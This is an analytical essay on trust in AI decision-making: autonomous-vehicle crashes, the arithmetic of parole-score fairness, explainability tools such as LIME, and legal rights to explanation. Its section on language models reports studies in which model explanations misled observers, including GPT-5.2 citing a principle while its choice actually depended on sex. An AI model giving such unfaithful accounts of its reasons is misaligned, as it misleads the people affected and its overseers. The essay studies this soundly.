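Bolander would still ask whether anyone could explain the remaining crashes. An explanation helps engineers prevent the next crash and courts decide who should pay, but it is hard to see why its absence should outweigh more than 800 avoided injury crashes. A human driver's behavior is also not always easier to explain than a machine's. After the Williston crash, investigators could reconstruct what the car had done almost second by second, but they could not determine why its driver had not been paying attention. They needed Tesla's help and its proprietary software to read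 the data, but that loss of transparency has more to do with access than with how a neural network works.

The demand for quality on all parameters has more force here, because an average can hide a particular weakness. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California declared Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Roadworks change from day to day, and Bolander says developers can never list every situation of this sort. The regulator let Waymo keep driving in cities, where its record was good. After Williston, the NTSB likewise recommended limiting a system to the conditions in which it has proved itself. This rule seems more workable than requiring the system to be at least as good as people everywhere.

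### Parole scores and the meaning of fairness

An organisation can apply the second principle only if it can tell whether AI has made its decisions fairer. Bolander thinks biased historical data most likely explain the racial gap in the reoffending scores that ProPublica examined, but accurate data can also produce such a gap.

Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 30% will. In both groups, the program misses 40% of the people who go on to reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags as dangerous do reoffend.

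| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders missed | 200 (40%) | 120 (40%) |
| Others wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A person in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a dangerous rating as a similar person in group B. The general relation is

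false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

where p is the group's reoffending rate, v the precision and s the sensitivity. If v and s are the same for both groups and p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone.

The program could equalise the false-positive rates by lowering group A's to 17%, but at the same precision it could then catch only about 26% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% in group B. Victims of crime in group A's neighbourhoods might well call that unfair.

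So unequal error rates alone do not show that the data were biased. The data may have been biased, since records of reoffending are usually records of arrests, and if the police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high. But showing this requires separate evidence, and correcting the records would not make the error rates equal if the true rates of reoffending still differed.

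The arithmetic applies equally to a judge or parole board, since it does not depend on who makes the prediction. The instruction to "enhance fairness" is therefore incomplete until an organisation decides which kind of error matters most for the decision. The organisation then has to compare the program with the people it would replace on that measure.

### Machines compared with real people

Aleksandra Przegalinska of Kozminski University in Warsaw thinks that critics of AI often neglect the second half of this comparison. In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, she responds to Dariusz Jemielniak, who argues that AI systematically makes organisations less rational. She objects that he measures machines against an idealised picture of human judgement. Jemielniak complains that AI cannot assess whether it is solving the right problem. Przegalinska replies that many organisations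 can't either, and cites Diane Vaughan's study of how routine and culture at NASA suppressed the warning signs before the Challenger disaster.

She also doubts that a list of failures can support a general conclusion. One well-known healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care to measure their need for it, which skewed its results because use of healthcare differed by race. In her view, the remedy is to choose a better measure and audit the results. On parole scores, she cites an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. She concludes that neither people nor algorithms are good enough at the task.

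Bolander lists machine faults without listing human ones, so her objection applies there. It doesn't apply to his first principle, which requires only that AI match what it replaces, however poor that is.

The best reply to Przegalinska is that even a fair comparison may not predict what happens in use. In Copenhagen the program found more cardiac arrests than real dispatchers did, but it did not measurably help them. A program that many courts use also repeats the same mistake in all of them, whereas a harsh judge affects only the people who come before that judge, and a colleague may see things differently. Przegalinska herself calls for careful evaluation, and describes the evidence on whether AI helps organisations to question their own assumptions as "genuinely mixed". If so, it is reasonable to expect anyone who wants to introduce a system to show first that it works where it will be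 used.

### Whether moral judgement is lost too

Bolander and Przegalinska both judge the matter by how well decisions turn out. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, see something else at risk. They distinguish reckoning, the calculation that computers do, from judgement, which also takes imagination, empathy and reflection. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they hold that people work out which values matter while judging a particular situation, whereas a computer must be given those values in advance, as fixed goals or data.

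They then argue that people's moral norms guide their decisions, but the way people decide also changes those norms. If calculation gradually replaces judgement, people may come to see the two as the same. In a shorter version for MIT Sloan Management Review, they warn that what people believe is right may become simply the "correct" result of a calculation. They have little faith in efforts to build "responsible AI", because programmers would first have to turn moral judgement into rules or data, and it would then no longer be judgement.

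One of their examples is a wearable device that tracks health. Its makers define health by what the device can measure, and users start to aim for those numbers. This is a serious difficulty for Bolander's first principle, because if people come to define health as a good score on the device, it will pass any test of quality they set.

The best reply to Moser and colleagues is that a change in morality need not be a loss. They say that morality develops as people meet new experiences and technical possibilities, so they need to show that this particular change makes it poorer. Their examples don't show this. Parents were annoyed when their children learned to bark orders at voice assistants, but that is weak evidence of lasting moral decline. Their account of the technology is also dated, since a language model can discuss which values are at stake in a case that nobody described to it beforehand.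 They could answer that nothing matters to the model, whatever it writes.

It is also unclear how readily people give up their judgement. The Tesla drivers did, and died as a result. The Copenhagen dispatchers continued to rely on their own judgement, including in 22 calls where the program was right and they were wrong. Neither case involved much moral deliberation, so a closer test would be to take a tool away from caseworkers or parole boards after some years of use and see whether they still raise considerations it left out.

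## Explaining a decision and answering for it

If a machine refuses a prisoner parole, the prisoner may want to know why, even if the machine is almost always right. Bolander thinks this demand is reasonable and distinguishes two ways of meeting it. *Explainability of* a decision means that others can use outside tools to find out what led to it. *Explainability by* the decision-maker means that whoever made the decision can explain it and discuss it further.

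He illustrates the difference with a hedgehog that risks crossing a busy street. Zoologists who knew enough about hedgehogs might be able to explain its behaviour, but the hedgehog could never tell them its reasons. If a person took the same risk, we would expect them to be able to say why.

### What LIME can show

Bolander's example of an explainability tool is LIME, from 2016. It hides different parts of a picture, records how a network's answer changes each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It then marks the parts with the largest weights. He would expect LIME to mark the marzipan balls in the picture of a simnel cake that Instagram's filter blocked. That would hint at what went wrong, but nobody could ask the filter a follow-up question.

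Even the hint may be wrong, because the weighted sum only approximates the network. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives the example of a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, an explanation tool may attribute the predictions to age. That explanation would correctly predict many of the program's decisions but hide its use of ethnicity. Peters also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that if such an explanation were completely faithful to the model, nobody would need the original model.

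### The two doctors

In the companion paper, Bolander asks what it means to trust a system that, like any neural network, will sometimes be wrong. He imagines a choice between two family doctors. One almost never makes mistakes, but when she does, she can't say why or give any reasonable assurance that it won't happen again. The other makes a few more mistakes, but can explain them and normally learns from them. He thinks most people would probably prefer the doctor who explains, and concludes that trust is not only about accuracy. He believes that only explainability could give people the same trust in AI that they can have in one another.

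He has no survey to support this, and the second doctor in his example has two advantages: she can explain her mistakes and learn from them. If she explained every mistake well but then made it again, few patients would choose her over a more accurate colleague, so much of her appeal must come from the learning. Machines can also have one ability without the other. Developers can train a network on its past errors without understanding those errors, and a language model may explain an error well to one patient and repeat it with the next.

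Explanation also lets people correct mistakes, a use that the example leaves out. If a doctor says she is prescribing a drug because the patient has no allergies, a patient who does have one can correct her before any harm is done. The patient would not have that chance with a doctor who gave no reasons, even if that doctor were more accurate.

### Whether people can explain themselves

Bolander grants that nobody can describe all the reasoning behind a decision, but he thinks people can usually name the decisive factors, partly because they use language to weigh their options.

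John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human decisions are no more transparent than those of machines, so demanding more transparency from machines is a double standard. Peters, who rejects the argument, describes an experiment that its supporters cite. Participants looked at pictures of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures, handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

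So people can invent reasons without knowing it. But choosing between two strangers' faces is a quick matter of taste, whereas Bolander was thinking of conscious deliberation. The experiment is probably a better guide to a job interview, where first impressions matter a lot, than to a parole board that has to reach a written decision through argument.

A related position, the symmetry thesis, holds that decisions are not wrong just because they are automated. What matters is the decision and its justification, whoever or whatever made it. A rushed doctor who phones to announce heart surgery and hangs up treats the patient no better than a machine that gave no reasons. On this view, people have a claim to an explanation when a decision seriously affects their lives and some person or institution is responsible for explaining it. Bolander could accept this, but his second principle requires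 only AI to enhance explainability, so he would have to widen his demand to include human decision-makers such as the job centre's caseworkers.

Peters replies to Zerilli and colleagues that giving a reason for a past decision can also shape later ones. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience commits herself to treating other applicants the same way, and people will criticise her if she doesn't. A reason that was false when she gave it can therefore become true of her later decisions. When participants in the face experiments saw the same pairs again, they kept choosing the face they had defended. In another experiment, researchers misled people into believing they had taken the opposite view on a political question. Many still held that view a week later, especially if they had argued for it.

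This is a good argument for asking people for their reasons, although the supporting experiments are slightly alarming, because the participants were loyal to a choice they had never made. The argument also depends on someone noticing inconsistencies. Peters infers from the rarity of complaints that people mostly act on the reasons they give, but a rejected applicant usually sees only one decision. He acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

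Bolander was also writing about separate programs, such as LIME, that explain a network without influencing it. A language model writes both the answer and the explanation, and both can affect what it writes later in the same conversation. But the next applicant's case will normally be handled in a new conversation, where the model's earlier reasons don't constrain it.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

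In his slides *Explaining Your Failures*, Bolander (2018) wrote that a model would ideally explain that it had mistaken a trailer for a road sign because it saw a big white rectangle with text. The example evidently refers to the first Tesla crash. Most people would accept such an explanation, but it would probably have been false, since the investigators found no record that the car had detected the truck.

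Language models now produce sentences like that about almost anything. Checking them is hard because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the faithfulness of explanations an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

One sensible test is whether an explanation helps others to predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then guessed how it would answer a similar question that differed in at most two details. They guessed once without seeing the explanation and once with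 it, for 7,000 pairs of questions in all. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behaviour. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

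However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessers got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so its choice had depended on sex, which its explanation did not mention.

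Mayne and colleagues believe that their models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers genuine introspection unlikely. The gains do not show which view is right, since a model's explanations and answers come from the same training and could match for that reason alone. It is also unclear whether larger models will solve the problem. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, but that study measured something different, whether a model could edit a text so that its own answer changed.

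A smaller experiment, reported in Rastogi's (2026) *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, comes closer to the position of a rejected applicant. Rastogi had small open models choose between short profiles, for example of films, and state what a rejected one lacked, then added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. In one run with three models, cases where this fact changed the choice but an irrelevant sentence did not outnumbered the reverse by about 3.6 to 1, so the stated reason seemed to matter. But the effect was not significant with three other models, or when the original three chose from six profiles instead of four. About 32% of the specific complaints were untrue because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact, though an applicant could at least spot such an error.

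The outside tools also have problems. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of odd behaviour by changing a prompt and running the model again. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which such changes would matter. Three tools for reading a network's internal activity did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier research.

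LIME also works by changing the input and running the system again. Karvonen and colleagues say a full investigation costs one or two dollars, but warn that many of the resulting explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Still, an organisation that wants to know why its system turned someone down could start by changing one fact at a time, which seems safer than asking the system to explain itself.

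Bolander's definition of explainability does not require the explanation to be accurate. He had little reason to add that requirement in 2019, when it was hard to get any explanation from a neural network. But he expects people to name the factors that determined a decision, and by that standard GPT-5.2's answer about the car is not an explanation. Language models have therefore met the part of his definition about dialogue, but only partly met the part about causes. They have done so without the built-in planning and logic that he thought such systems would almost certainly need.

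### Flexibility, guarantees and proofs

Bolander calls the trade-off between flexibility and control fundamental and unavoidable, and concludes that making systems more intelligent will not meet every demand. For databases and electronic voting, he says, we still want proof that the system will always behave as intended.

Language models are far more flexible than Instagram's filter, yet also easier to direct. A bank that changed its lending principles could now put the new ones into the model's instructions instead of retraining a network, but it still could not guarantee that the model would follow them. Language models have since increased control without providing guarantees, whereas Bolander treats the two as if they rise and fall together.

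Guarantees are possible, however, for some of what these models produce. They can write proofs that a computer can check, both in mathematics and about software. For example, a model might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Nobody needs to understand how the model found the proof, because a separate program checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The model is still opaque, but that no longer matters for the property it has proved. This is an exception to Bolander's trade-off, and it covers the kind of system for which he most wanted guarantees.

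Proof doesn't extend far into decisions about people. A proof covers only what someone has stated exactly, so a proof about memory errors doesn't cover other faults. A bank could state that changing an applicant's sex must never change the result, and might in principle have that checked. But nobody can state exactly what makes a loan fair or a training course right for an unemployed person, just as nobody could define unacceptable nudity for Instagram.

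Bolander's remedy is to combine connectionist learning with an explicit symbolic language that a system can use to explain its decisions. A language model paired with a proof checker is a looser combination than he had in mind, since the symbolic part only checks the result. His closer integration faces the same difficulty as LIME. If the network decides and a symbolic part explains the decision afterwards, the explanation may again be wrong. It would be reliable only if the explicit reasons determined the decision, but then the system might lose some of the flexibility that made the network attractive.

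### Who answers for the decision

Bolander tells organisations to reflect carefully on what they use AI for, and considers what they owe the people affected by a decision. He suggests that it may sometimes be enough for a human expert to explain the algorithm's decision, perhaps with the help of other tools. He has no theory of responsibility, and does not say who should answer for a bad decision, who may overturn it or who should make up for the harm.

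Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, show how this arrangement can turn out. They studied three organisations where experts had to present AI decisions that they could not easily overrule. At one of them, a large German bank, loan consultants decided on loans themselves until 2017. After that, they entered the customer's details, clicked a button and passed on the result. When the system refused a loan, it gave them a page of reasons that often made no sense to them. One consultant asked how an applicant with an above-average income and no debts could be in an "unstable financial situation".

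Consultants were afraid of looking unnecessary, so they kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave their own reasons. One found it convenient to blame inflation or the currency market for a new income threshold, since the customer had no way of knowing. Another told a customer that he had a problematic credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about.

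The bank had therefore kept a person to talk to customers but not to decide their cases, which is the reverse of the partial automation that Bolander recommends. This arrangement also removed the benefit that Peters sees in human reasons, because a consultant who names an income threshold doesn't decide the next customer's case either, and so can't apply the threshold there.

Things went better at a seed company where a machine had taken over the sorting of seeds. When supply managers asked why it had rejected a batch, the expert sorters at first gave vague answers too, talking about colour. The managers complained that they couldn't plan deliveries with such answers. The sorters then studied the machine's images, worked out what some of the patterns meant for growth, and began to explain them at weekly meetings. Managers came to rely on these explanations when buyers complained.

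Mayer and colleagues attribute much of the difference to feedback. The sorters dealt with the same managers every week, while a bank customer might apply for a loan once in several years and try another bank if the explanation sounded odd. Three organisations are too few to show how common invented explanations are. But most people who face an important automated decision are in the customer's position, and can't rely on a long working relationship to get the truth.

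### The right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. An organisation that takes such decisions must give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taylor (2023) notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

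The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that such a customer can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The bank consultants' invented thresholds would not meet that standard.

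Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people take based on an AI system's output. It applies to many high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and entitles those affected to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear how much anyone can achieve with Article 86 before then.

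Taylor doubts that a right to an explanation can give people what they want from it, which is often the reasons for a decision. She thinks reasons are difficult or even impossible to extract from an automated system, and she recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. Audits of outcomes could reveal that a bank refuses one group too often, but they would not have helped the customer with the supposed bad credit history, who needed to know the real ground for the refusal in order to dispute it. For that, he needed only what Taylor calls a difference maker, a fact without which the decision would have gone the other way, and not the machine's reasons in any deep sense. The bank could have looked for a difference maker by running his application again with a detail changed.
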